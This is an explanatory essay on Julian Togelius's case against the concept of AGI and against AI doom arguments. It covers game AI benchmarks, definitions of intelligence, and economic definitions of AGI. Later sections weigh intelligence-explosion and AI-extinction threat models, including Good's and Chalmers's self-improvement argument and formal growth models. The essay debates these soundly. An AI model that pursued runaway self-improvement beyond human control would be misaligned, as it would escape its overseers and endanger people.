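# Julian Togelius's case against the idea of AGI and against AI doom arguments

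## Who is Julian Togelius, and what does his book say about AGI?

Julian Togelius is a computer scientist who studies artificial intelligence (AI) in games. He criticizes two ideas common in public debate about AI. The first is that researchers are on the way to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a machine able to think about anything a person can. The second is that such a machine would probably destroy humanity. He makes his case on his blog and in a short book for general readers, *Artificial General Intelligence* (MIT Press, 2024), and he opposes heavy regulation of AI in both.

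Togelius came to AI with a background in philosophy and psychology, according to *Julian Togelius, Artificial General Intelligence*, Amore's (2025) review of the book. He began his doctorate in 2004 and worked on games from the start. Togelius (2022) recalls that his second paper, on evolving neural networks to drive in a racing game, won a best paper award at a large conference, and that many people thought the prize should have gone to "serious" research. After five and a half years at the IT University of Copenhagen, he announced on his blog that he would join New York University (NYU) in January 2015. He became director of the Game Innovation Lab there, and Mobile Dev Memo's *AI and video games (with Julian Togelius)* introduced him by that title in May 2026. In *Advice for young researchers*, posted on 10 November, Togelius (2026) writes that he is moving to a new university and recruiting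 a whole new lab.

Togelius also co-founded modl.ai, which sells AI tools to game developers. He signed *Agentic Procedural Content Generation*, a March 2026 message to fellow researchers, as "Head of AI" at Nof1, which works on AI for financial trading. Both firms depend on AI models, so rules on those models could cost them money, which is relevant when he argues against such rules.

### The ideas he disputes

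Togelius's main complaint about the term "AGI" is that people use it in several ways. Most often they mean a hypothetical AI system that can do all, or nearly all, of the thinking humans can do. A superintelligence would be far more capable than any human at nearly all mental work. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that learn to predict text. Much of the current argument is about whether they lead to AGI.

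An intelligence explosion is the predicted runaway process in which an AI improves itself, gets better at improving itself, and so on. The British mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965, and his argument has three steps:

1. People will one day build a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine can design a better machine than people can.
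3. The better machine is a better designer too, so the cycle repeats, and human intelligence falls far behind.

The philosopher David Chalmers made this argument more precise in *The Singularity* in 2010. He wrote "AI" for a machine at human level, "AI+" for one above it and "AI++" for one as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Each premise holds only if nothing prevents it, such as a disaster or a decision to stop. Chalmers also noted that the argument depends heavily on how people reach human level, because they need a method they can extend. Having children, for example, produces human-level intelligence, but nobody can improve that method a little and get a genius every time.

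Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, asked in *Superintelligence* (2014) how fast the process would run. He expressed the growth rate of a system's intelligence as dI/dt = O/R, where O is the design effort put into the system and R is its "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it further. Once the system does most of its own design work, O grows along with I. Intelligence then grows exponentially if R stays constant, but at a constant rate if R rises in proportion to I. An explosion therefore depends on how quickly improvements get harder compared with how quickly the designer gets better, which logic alone can't settle.

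Arguments for doom add premises about what the machine would do with its abilities, because these steps alone don't show that it would be dangerous. Togelius replies that the word "intelligence" is too vague to support the argument.

### How games raised the question of generality

His doubts about that word come from a practical problem in his own field. When IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, the win looked like a milestone for machine intelligence. In *General General Game AI*, Togelius and Yannakakis describe the program as a standard procedure for searching through moves and replies, with many modifications specific to chess and a highly tuned formula for scoring positions. It could only play chess. They think one could say the same of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go.

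Togelius explained on his blog how researchers end up tailoring programs to particular games. They are supposed to build an AI and then test it on a game, but in practice a researcher plays the game for a while, imagines how a program might play it, and tunes the program until it does. Competitions, including some he had started, made this worse. Scores rose from year to year, while the part of the winning program that anyone would call intelligent got smaller. Several early entrants in the simulated car racing contest relied on machine learning, but in later years programs made largely of hand-written driving rules beat them. An agent with almost no AI in it won several rounds of the StarCraft contest.

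The remedy was to make programs play games that their authors had not seen, a line of research called general game playing. Togelius and Yannakakis describe three such tests, each of them imperfect:

| Test | Games | What the program receives | New games |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Game Playing Competition | Mostly board-like games with nothing hidden | The complete code of the game | A few for each contest |
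| Arcade Learning Environment | Classic games for the Atari 2600 console | Only the picture on the screen | None: all the games are known |
| General Video Game AI Competition | About 80 games, mostly adapted from 1980s arcade titles | Part of the game's state, and a simulator for trying out moves | Ten for each contest |

Togelius helped create the last of these. In these competitions, unlike in the single-game contests, general methods of search and learning beat the "clever hacks" by a wide margin. The best programs in the two competitions that supplied code or a simulator used Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing the game onward at random many times, then focuses more on the moves that turn out well.

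At this stage Togelius wrote about general intelligence as something researchers could aim at and measure. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) proposed using games to measure it. Togelius (2016) called reliable benchmarks of general intelligence "crucial" for people working on AGI and listed the properties that games used for this purpose should have. One was that they should be good games, since much of the fun of a well-designed game comes from learning it. In his chapter *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016), he wrote that an AI that could play almost any video game and create many kinds of them would be intelligent "by any reasonable standard". He and Yannakakis opened their paper by calling general intelligence "arguably the grand goal" of AI research.

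In September 2024, in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, Togelius (2024) called AGI "a useless, even misleading concept". He had changed his view, but less than the two quotations suggest. He and Yannakakis had explained general intelligence as "the capacity to solve multiple problems, not just one", which is a matter of degree, and they asked for programs that could handle any game "within a given range". Togelius can still want broader programs in that sense. He seems to have dropped the idea that a wide enough set of tests would one day cover the whole of intelligence. According to the 2016 chapter, game benchmarks did not do so yet, but there was no reason why they would not eventually.

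Some of his colleagues had already drawn a more pessimistic conclusion from the same history. In *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, Machlanski et al. (2024) argue that AI has succeeded at games without bringing AGI any nearer, and they cite Togelius as an example of the early optimism.

### Can AI learn a game it has never seen?

Language models were not built to play games. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which Togelius co-wrote, adapts the General Video Game AI framework to test them. Researchers can quickly write new games and levels for it, so a model gains little from having memorised the old ones. In an NYU Tandon interview, *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, Togelius said of the models, "They absolutely suck. All of them." He was puzzled that a model could write a playable game from one prompt and then be unable to play it.

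On 24 February 2026, Togelius announced a position paper, "What can we learn about AGI from game AI?", written with Graham Todd, Sam Earle and Yannakakis, on the Google Groups mailing list *Computational Intelligence and Games*. This is probably the paper that brought him press coverage that year. The fuller accounts, *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* from NYU's engineering school, NYU Tandon, and Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, describe an argument that relies on other people's studies. NYU Tandon's summary of the coverage, *Humans Can Still Beat AI at Video Games*, says his research "found" that humans learn unfamiliar games far faster than any AI, which suggests an experiment.

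The argument covers each of the main methods of game AI. Programs that learn by trial and error become experts in the exact game they practised on, but can fail when colours or positions on the screen change. Programs that plan ahead need a fast, accurate simulator, which most modern video games lack. Language models learn from text and have seen few records of how games respond to a player's actions. When they have seemed to play well, engineers had often built tools for that one game to read the screen, keep notes and press the buttons. Togelius and his co-authors write that a language model faces "almost certain failure" in a game it has not seen. They argue that AI writes software well because programming resembles a game with clear rules and quick feedback, and the models have had enormous practice at it.

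The evidence for "far faster" is weak. According to Popular Science, one kind of trial-and-error learner may need four million key presses, or about 37 hours of continuous play, to finish a game, while an average person works out even wholly new mechanics in under ten hours. That is a gap of roughly four to one, and the two figures are not directly comparable, because finishing a game takes more than working out how it functions. People also bring years of experience handling objects to their first minute of play, as the authors stress.

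Their proposed test is much more demanding than anything in that comparison. An AI would have to play and win the top 100 games on Steam (the main online shop for computer games) or Apple's App Store, without having trained on them and in about as much playing time as a human needs. They call this a challenge that researchers are "nowhere near solving and not even seriously attempting".

When the paper appeared, the evidence supported it. *AI GameStore* (2026), a test released the same month by other researchers, ran seven models on 100 games, and the best model scored under 10% of the human average on most of them. The ARC Prize Foundation then launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles without instructions, in which players have to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The designers, led by the AI researcher François Chollet, left out language and trivia and relied only on basic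 notions such as cause and effect, according to The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs at pretty basic thinking*. The foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve all the puzzles and that the leading models scored under 1%.

Eight months later OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The difference supports the complaint that performance drops without the supporting software. But 70.3% is far from "almost certain failure", and the better setup was adapted for a family of models rather than tailored to each game.

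ARC-AGI-3 is only one test, and developers can practise on its published games. *DiG-bench* (2026), from August, is a useful check because it has its own 70 games about discovering hidden rules. Counting the best model for each game, the models beat 57 of the 70. On levels that both had beaten, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro needed 46 steps on average and people needed 49, a difference well within chance. This counts against the claim that humans always learn a new game in far fewer moves, although the comparison leaves out every level the model failed. The models beat only nine of the 20 hardest games, whereas each of the 70 was beaten by at least one person on a first attempt.

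Togelius's case is stronger on two other points, learning from repeated play and playing commercial games, the subject of his Steam test. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) had AI systems repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game, and as of July found little sign that they learned from it. The closest match to the Steam test is a benchmark in *Game2Player* (2026), from November, which can use any downloadable game. The strongest commercial models get about 60% of the way through its tasks. Partial progress is easier than winning. A smaller model in the same study made 31.2% progress on average but completed 15.0% of its tasks. So the models no longer routinely fail at such games, but they are not close to winning the top 100.

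Togelius thinks AGI is a useless concept, so it is odd that he uses games to argue that AGI is far away. He can do both if he is arguing that a generally intelligent machine, whatever people mean by that, should at least be able to pick up a new video game. Unlike an argument about definitions, this one could be weakened by future AI scores on games.

### The book

*Artificial General Intelligence* came out on 24 September 2024. Togelius had worked on it for about two years, including much of a sabbatical. He wrote it for as large an audience as possible and described its subject as "a confused and confusing idea". Amore goes through the book chapter by chapter.

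The book begins with what AI had already done. Its examples run from Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems from Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*, through Deep Blue and AlphaGo to software that recognises or generates images. Several of these systems outdid every human at their task. They had very little in common, and each was good at one thing or a few closely related things, which people in the field call "narrow" AI.

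In the next three chapters, Togelius looks for a definition of general intelligence. He considers the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from psychology, which sorts mental abilities into broad and narrow ones, but finds it too limited because it omits dealing with other people and managing one's own body. Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences includes more but lacks rigour. Togelius also draws on ethology, the study of animal behaviour, to suggest that human intelligence would look to another species like "yet another idiosyncratic set of cognitive abilities" that suits one way of life. A definition from computer science is the capacity to solve all possible problems, which nobody could test.

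So Togelius sorts the AGIs of science fiction by their features. They differ in whether they can do any task immediately or have to learn it, whether they resemble people or are alien, whether they have bodies, and whether they are made up of many agents working as one. The most mundane is "clippy on steroids", named after the paperclip assistant in old versions of Microsoft Office. It is a bundle of services that can do whatever a trained person could do remotely. He settles on a relative definition of AGI, as systems "significantly more generally capable than any" of those in use at the time of writing. Taken literally, that definition sets a higher standard each time the technology improves, and the models of late 2026 arguably meet the standard of 2024.

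The technical chapters single out two routes to more general systems. One is self-supervised learning, the method behind language models. The developer hides the next word of a text and the model predicts it. The text supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label the data by hand. This method works for surprisingly many tasks, because people can rephrase them as completing a text. Togelius lists its drawbacks as bias, unreliability and weakness at reasoning and mathematics, and suggests giving models other tools. The point about mathematics is out of date. By November 2026 Togelius himself was writing that AI agents, "terrible at maths" two years before, had become "in some senses, superhuman" at it.

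The other route is open-ended learning, which is closer to his own research. One program generates problems or virtual worlds, and other programs try to solve them. As the solvers improve, the first program makes its problems harder, and in principle this can continue indefinitely. Togelius had already connected generating problems with solving them in his 2016 chapter, where he argued that making games takes kinds of intelligence that playing them does not.

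The last chapters cover the consequences of AI. Togelius thinks the question of machine consciousness is probably unanswerable, since there is no agreed account of consciousness in humans. He rejects the prospect of extinction by AI, partly because "building agentic systems is a choice". He takes job losses, bias, misinformation and cyberattacks more seriously, though mostly without alarm. He expects new kinds of work to replace the old, and AI defences to be used against AI hackers. He ends the book by calling for open research and warning that restrictive rules would be obsolete within months.

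Amore, who reviewed the book for *Universa*, a philosophy journal at the University of Padua, calls it an excellent introduction. He praises the explanations, the glossary, and the way Togelius shows that a problem can lie in how people frame a question. His one reservation is that readers who already know the main themes of AI will get more out of it. The review describes the book's contents reliably but is much less useful as a test of its arguments. Amore writes that Togelius "completely rejected and demystified" the extinction scenario, citing as his example the *Terminator* films and a machine in charge of nuclear launches. He doesn't mention Good, Chalmers and Bostrom, whose argument depends on neither.

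## Why does he say that AGI cannot be defined?

Four months after the book came out, Togelius (2025) made the argument in a blog post, *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*. He starts with the most literal meaning of "AGI", finds a fault in it, tries to fix it, and repeats the process until he calls the exercise exhausting. Roughly, none of the definitions he tries is both precise and relevant to what people care about.

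### A machine that can do everything

Taken literally, AGI would be a system that can solve every possible problem within some fixed time. Togelius says the No Free Lunch theorem makes this impossible. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. To see why, suppose two closed boxes each hold a 0 or a 1, and the task is to find a 1 on the first look.

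| Left box | Right box | Open left first | Open right first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | fails | fails |
| 0 | 1 | fails | succeeds |
| 1 | 0 | succeeds | fails |
| 1 | 1 | succeeds | succeeds |

Each order succeeds in two of the four cases. No order succeeds in both of the middle rows, so no method can solve every version of the problem in one look. Adding more boxes doesn't help, because if all fillings are equally likely, the contents of the opened boxes give no clue about the closed ones.

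But real problems are not a uniform sample of all possible problems. If whoever fills the boxes usually puts the 1 on the left, it's better to open the left box first. Real problems have many such regularities, and a method that exploits them can outperform others at nearly everything people want done. The theorem therefore rules out a machine that solves every possible problem, but not one that can do whatever a person can. Togelius doesn't rely much on the theorem either, and he doubts that a space of all possible problems would have much to do with the ones humans care about.

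Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), who include the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, rely on the theorem more heavily in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that a machine that spread finite energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each, and that humans are specialists too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had already objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time and memory, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That seems right, but a machine that could handle the same problems would still be what most people mean by AGI, and the only remaining objection would be to calling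 it "general".

### Is intelligence a single quantity?

Togelius next considers a more modest definition, a computer that is good at roughly the kinds of thinking people are good at. He asks what counts as thinking. His candidates include falling in love, tying shoelaces, making a carbonara, planning a vacation, being a good friend, and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He also asks how much training or prompting the system may have, and whether it would need to be bad at the things humans are bad at. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that even "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools.

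Psychologists do have a measure they call general intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a statistical method called factor analysis extracts a single factor, g, that accounts for much of this correlation. Togelius objects that g depends on which tests psychologists happened to invent, and that different tests would give a different measure.

This objection is weaker than it sounds when applied to people. In *Just One g* (2004), psychologists gave three dissimilar sets of tests to 436 adults, and the g factors from the three sets correlated almost perfectly, at 0.99 or higher. His objection works better for machines. The g factor describes how abilities vary together across people, and a pocket calculator shows that a machine's abilities need not go together in the same way. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel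 (2026) similarly note that language models can already beat the human average on IQ tests, but that this does not establish human-level AGI. At best, the tests track some wider set of abilities in humans.

In 2007 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition, "universal intelligence", that doesn't mention people at all. They score an agent π as follows:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

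The sum runs over every computable environment μ. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million, so simple environments count for far more than complicated ones. The No Free Lunch theorem therefore doesn't apply, because it assumes that every problem counts equally.

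However, nobody can compute the score exactly. To find K(μ), one would have to run all the shorter programs and see whether any of them generates μ. Some of them never finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which ones. Researchers can still compute approximations, so this problem alone doesn't rule out the definition. Togelius (2023) makes a different objection in *Analogies for thinking about intelligence as a quantity*, writing that technical definitions of this kind seem "hopelessly far from how we normally use the word".

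In that post, Togelius mainly disputes the assumption that intelligence is a single quantity without an upper limit. Mass is such a quantity, with a simple definition that doesn't refer to any particular organism or machine. IQ doesn't qualify, because the tests only rank people and have a ceiling, so nobody can score 500 however many questions they get right. Togelius suggests that intelligence might instead resemble colour, which has separate components that each have a maximum, or speed, which needs a direction, so that going north rules out going south. Or it might be like funniness. People roughly agree that some jokes are funnier than others, but if the funniest joke you know is a 10, it's hard to imagine one that scores 100. He doesn't choose between these comparisons and admits that he is confused. He concludes that many arguments about AI depend on the unstated assumption that intelligence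 is like mass, and that there is no reason to believe it is.

Any single score also depends on how one combines the separate abilities. Suppose one system scores 95 and 15 on two abilities, while another scores 50 on both. The uneven system is ahead by 55 to 50 on the ordinary average, but behind by 38 to 50 on the geometric mean (the square root of the product), which penalises weak spots. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) favours measures that penalise unevenness, on the grounds that the ordinary average hides how unbalanced current systems are. That preference is reasonable, but it is still a choice about what to value.

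But a system that beat people at every ability on the list would get a higher overall score under any sensible way of combining the scores. A superintelligence would come close to this. So one can define a machine far above humans without assuming that intelligence is like mass. The weights only affect the comparison when a system is better than people at some things and worse at others, as every system so far has been.

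In the 2025 post, Togelius returns to the book's comparison of humans with other animals. He writes that people are good at some things and bad at others, "even compared with a raven, a cuttlefish, or a Commodore 64". He says they rarely notice this because they have built a world where they mostly face problems they can handle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that humans can't detect electrical fields in water, and that almost any human plan would fail in the deep sea. Goldfeder and colleagues even say that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, is not objectively good at chess, since it's no longer difficult to write a program that plays much better.

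These comparisons are good evidence that human abilities are one odd collection among many possible ones. It's less clear that they make AGI a bad concept, because someone who wants to know whether a machine could replace an accountant doesn't need to compare it with a cuttlefish.

### The economic definition

The accountant is closer to the definition that Togelius takes most seriously. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the most defensible version Togelius can think of, the system could handle roughly 90% of the tasks that matter to the economy, not counting those in which it would have to handle objects itself. It would need only a simple prompt or a single example, and would compete with an average professional on speed, cost and quality.

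He still calls this definition "irredeemably broken", because technology keeps changing which tasks are valuable. He had already argued in his September 2024 post that once machines outperform people at some work, that work loses much of its value and people find something else to do.

Suppose there are 100 tasks that people are paid to do, and a new system counts as AGI because it can do 90 of them. Sixty of those 90 then become so cheap that nobody pays a person to do them, and 60 new paid tasks appear, none of which the system can do. The system can now do only 30 of the 100 paid tasks, so it no longer counts as AGI, even though its code hasn't changed.

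Smaller versions of this have happened before. Monks copied manuscripts by hand until the printing press arrived, and desktop publishing ended typesetting as a job. Togelius says that the economic definition, taken literally, implies that civilisation has already reached AGI several times. He also imagines taking a language model, a computer and a big battery to the distant past. The model could give advice about milking cows but couldn't milk them, and the economy of the time could support only a few advisers.

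The list could be fixed at a date, so that AGI means a system able to do 90% of the tasks that were valuable in January 2025. Togelius concedes that this is "a viable definition of something", but objects that AGI would then mean something else a year later. This is his weakest answer. Statisticians measure inflation with a basket of goods that they fix and then update from time to time, and inflation is still a useful concept. "AGI by the standards of January 2025" is clumsy, but people could test for it, and a system that passed would matter a great deal.

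A definition of AGI could instead include all the tasks that will ever become valuable. Togelius replies that nobody could then know whether a system was AGI without waiting decades to see what work people came up with. He writes that Jesus may have been a capable carpenter but couldn't have known that the world would one day need software engineers.

In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo looks at what people still earn once the economy has adjusted, rather than counting tasks. He assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power, and works out what happens as that power grows. People may keep some kinds of work, but their wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce what they do, and labour's share of total income falls towards zero.

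In the invented example, human wages could hold up if only people could do the 60 new tasks. If computers could do those as well, wages would eventually follow the price of computing, whatever the new tasks were. Economists can measure this without a list of jobs. But the test is slow, because it works only after the economy has adjusted. It can also mislead, because labour's share of income can fall for other reasons.

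Restrepo assumes what Togelius thinks won't happen. In the 2024 post, Togelius calls it "preposterous" to claim that any technology would be better than people at whatever work they invent in response to it. His evidence is that past machines each did a few things and couldn't learn new trades. A system that learned new work as fast as people do would also take over the 60 new tasks, so the history of those machines would be a poor guide. Whether anyone can build such a system is a factual question that arguing about definitions won't settle.

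Goldfeder and colleagues suggest replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do. What counts as important also changes over time, so Togelius could make much the same objection. But Goldfeder and colleagues would judge a system by how quickly it learns new tasks, and a fast learner could keep up with a changing list of important tasks.

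### Why "lazy" and "misleading"?

Many useful words have no exact definition, so Togelius needs a further argument for dropping the term "AGI". He calls it lazy because it lets people avoid saying which abilities they mean and which parts of life those abilities would affect. He calls it misleading mainly because listeners supply their own meaning. One person hears "autonomous robots" and another hears "a being with godlike powers", while the speaker may only mean a language model that writes very good code. He notes that the physicist David Deutsch even thinks a true AGI could be disobedient. The term also makes AGI sound like a single thing that arrives on a particular day, and many people hear it as a threat to replace them.

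Events in September 2026 fit this complaint. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said, "I do think we're there." Neither gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

Togelius does not always follow his own advice. *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, which he co-wrote with Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), calls the expectation that companies will soon achieve AGI "baseless". Any claim about whether AGI is near or far away requires the word to have a meaning.

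He does credit two people in the industry with more care. In his essay about "powerful AI", Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, avoids the term AGI, goes through particular fields in detail and admits which ones he knows little about. Legg, who helped popularise the term, co-wrote the 2023 Google DeepMind paper "Levels of AGI", which separates how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it can handle. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), "Levels of AGI" places leading language models at the first level, "Emerging AGI", and keeps the usual sense of the term for a higher one, "Competent AGI". A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult.

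Defining AGI in levels deals with the complaint that it sounds like a single event, because a system can reach the levels one at a time, but someone still has to decide which tasks to include. Togelius agrees with Legg that AGI may be better seen as a spectrum or an aspiration, but he thinks that is a good reason to stop using the word.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They describe an "illusion of consensus", in which a shared word hides disagreement about goals, and they want researchers to pursue several specific goals instead of AGI. But they don't think disagreement about a word is a defect in itself. People also disagree about what privacy and fairness mean, often because they have different values, and arguing about the words reveals those values. If AGI is such a word, a more precise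 term would not end the dispute, because people would still want different things from AI.

### Does the word need an exact boundary?

The most direct challenge to Togelius came in February 2026, in a *Nature* commentary by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego, who say that AGI is already here. According to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, they accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary but argue that people can recognise clear cases without one. For example, humans clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly doesn't.

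They then sort the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in the university's account. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle requires expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The top requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few humans make. The four say that leading language models have met the lower two, and that it would be unfair to demand more of a machine than of a person. They also use an animal comparison, but draw the opposite conclusion from it. An octopus can control its eight arms independently and people can't, so general intelligence can't require being able to do everything.

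Several philosophers objected in the comments on Daily Nous. Daniel Story pointed out that the four start from an informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, then dismiss the demand for a body as bias towards humans. Kenny Easwaran picked out the step that matters most for Togelius, where the four mention the view that general intelligence doesn't exist even in humans but set it aside as "too disconnected from most AI discourse". Goldfeder and colleagues published almost the same view that month, and Togelius's comparison with animals also suggests it.

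Clear cases do answer part of his argument. "Tall" is useful without an exact boundary, so the lack of a threshold can't by itself make the concept of AGI useless. But people who disagree about where "tall" begins still agree that it refers to height. When one person means a robot, another a digital copy of a human and a third a program that earns money, they disagree about what to measure, and pointing to humans and calculators doesn't resolve that. Those examples are also extremes, while the dispute is about language models, which lie in between.

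Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, leaves room for both sides by describing AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When the cloud was far away, everyone could point in its general direction, and the word was useful for contrast with narrow AI. As AI gets closer to the cloud, the differences between the ideas start to matter.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also keep part of the concept. They would drop the idea of a progression from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence, but still speak of general intelligence as a matter of degree, meaning the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. They conclude that strange failures on a small range of tasks don't show that a system lacks general intelligence. This poses a problem for Togelius's argument from games, although unfamiliar video games are a wider test than a single puzzle.

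### The Riemann hypothesis

One item on Togelius's list of kinds of thinking now looks different. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found while working with Claude (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

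This doesn't refute Togelius, who listed the hypothesis while asking what should count as thinking and never said that AI couldn't prove it. The proof also illustrates another of his questions, whether an ability has to come "out of the box". Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Torres's digest of reactions, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that contrasts these months of expert guidance with 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. Under Togelius's economic definition, which allows little more than a prompt, the October results would be better evidence of AGI than the much more famous proof.

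The proof also doesn't show that Claude can do the other things on the list. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reported that some people wondered whether the proof was the beginning of "advanced super intelligence". Togelius warns about this kind of leap from one remarkable result to a general level of ability.

The proof does make the list less useful for postponing the question. In January 2025, the list's range made AGI sound hopelessly open-ended. Each time AI manages another item, people have less left to disagree about. If one system could eventually do all the mental work on any reasonable list, it would meet most task-based definitions of AGI, and it would hardly matter that nobody had chosen between them.

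## Why does he reject the argument that AI could destroy humanity?

Togelius thinks arguments for doom depend on the same vague word, "intelligence". He made this case mainly in two blog posts, from 2020 and April 2023. Both also include claims about what software could do at the time, some of which are now out of date.

### Angels and pencils

In the 2020 post, Togelius compares the debate about superintelligence to medieval debates about angels. Thomas Aquinas and other leading philosophers seriously discussed how angels occupy space. To someone who doesn't believe in angels, the discussion has no content, however clever the participants. Much of the writing on superintelligence similarly felt to Togelius like a "word game" with little connection to the AI systems he worked on. He knew that writing well. He recommended Bostrom's book, and his favourite analysis of the intelligence explosion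 was by Chalmers.

He then tries defining "intelligence" in a way that suits the explosion argument, as "whatever is needed to make AI". More intelligence would then probably lead to better AI, as the argument requires. But making AI takes a great deal of know-how and material. Leonard Read pointed out in his 1958 essay "I, Pencil" that no single person knows how to make even a pencil, because the know-how and materials come from a huge number of people all over the world. AI is much harder to make. TensorFlow, a software library for neural networks, had 2.5 million lines of code at the time, and the core of the Linux operating system had 28 million, written by about 14,000 developers. Only a few companies could make modern processors, and they relied on specialised machinery and metals from a few known deposits.

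Togelius concludes that an AI that improved only one layer of the system it depends on, such as the design of its neural network, would almost certainly reach a limit, and that society as a whole is already the system that improves itself. Engineers use software to design better chips, and the chips run better software, so in this sense an intelligence explosion has been going on for a long time. He admits that "it's a silly definition", since a pandemic would also count as an intelligence explosion, but he argues that nobody has offered a better one.

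AI depends on the whole economy, but an AI that improves AI wouldn't have to replace that economy. A new researcher at an AI company can't mine rare metals, but can still make better AI with chips that other people made. The strength of Togelius's argument therefore depends on how far software can improve while the chips stay the same. He is surely right that there is a limit, but he doesn't say where it is, and a limit far above human ability wouldn't be very reassuring.

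Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, try to estimate this. The group includes the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. They model the growth of software quality, A, as follows:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, and progress speeds up if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Estimates of r for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. With the average values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of A takes about 76% as long as the one before, and progress becomes ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

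These estimates are uncertain, and for two of the three areas the range extends well below 1. The data also come from years in which companies were rapidly adding computing power, and some software ideas only work well at a large scale. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that r would be lower if the chips stayed the same. They also don't know whether researchers need ever larger experiments to test new ideas. If experiments must grow in proportion to the biggest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone can't cause an explosion. This is essentially Togelius's point about layers, and it is a good reason for doubt.

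In their November 2026 article, Hattiangadi and colleagues, including Togelius, reply to Chan's group. They write that bottlenecks could appear in hardware, data or some scientific idea that nobody has had yet. That makes an intelligence explosion uncertain, but it doesn't support their conclusion that any rational estimate of the chance of doom should be "minuscule". If nobody knows whether there is a bottleneck, the estimates should cover a wide range rather than be close to zero. They also ask why machines should be able to build something more intelligent than people when people don't know how. But people at DeepMind built AlphaGo even though none of them could play Go as well as it did.

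### Is Elden Ring an existential risk?

Togelius wrote his best-known post on the subject soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. In "Is Elden Ring an existential risk to humanity?", he imagines someone worrying that a popular fantasy video game might spread from computer to computer, improve itself and kill everyone. This person points out that Elden Ring takes up about 50 gigabytes and that nobody understands all of it. It can read and write files on millions of computers and communicate over the internet. It is also full of violence, and one of its themes is the collapse of civilisation.

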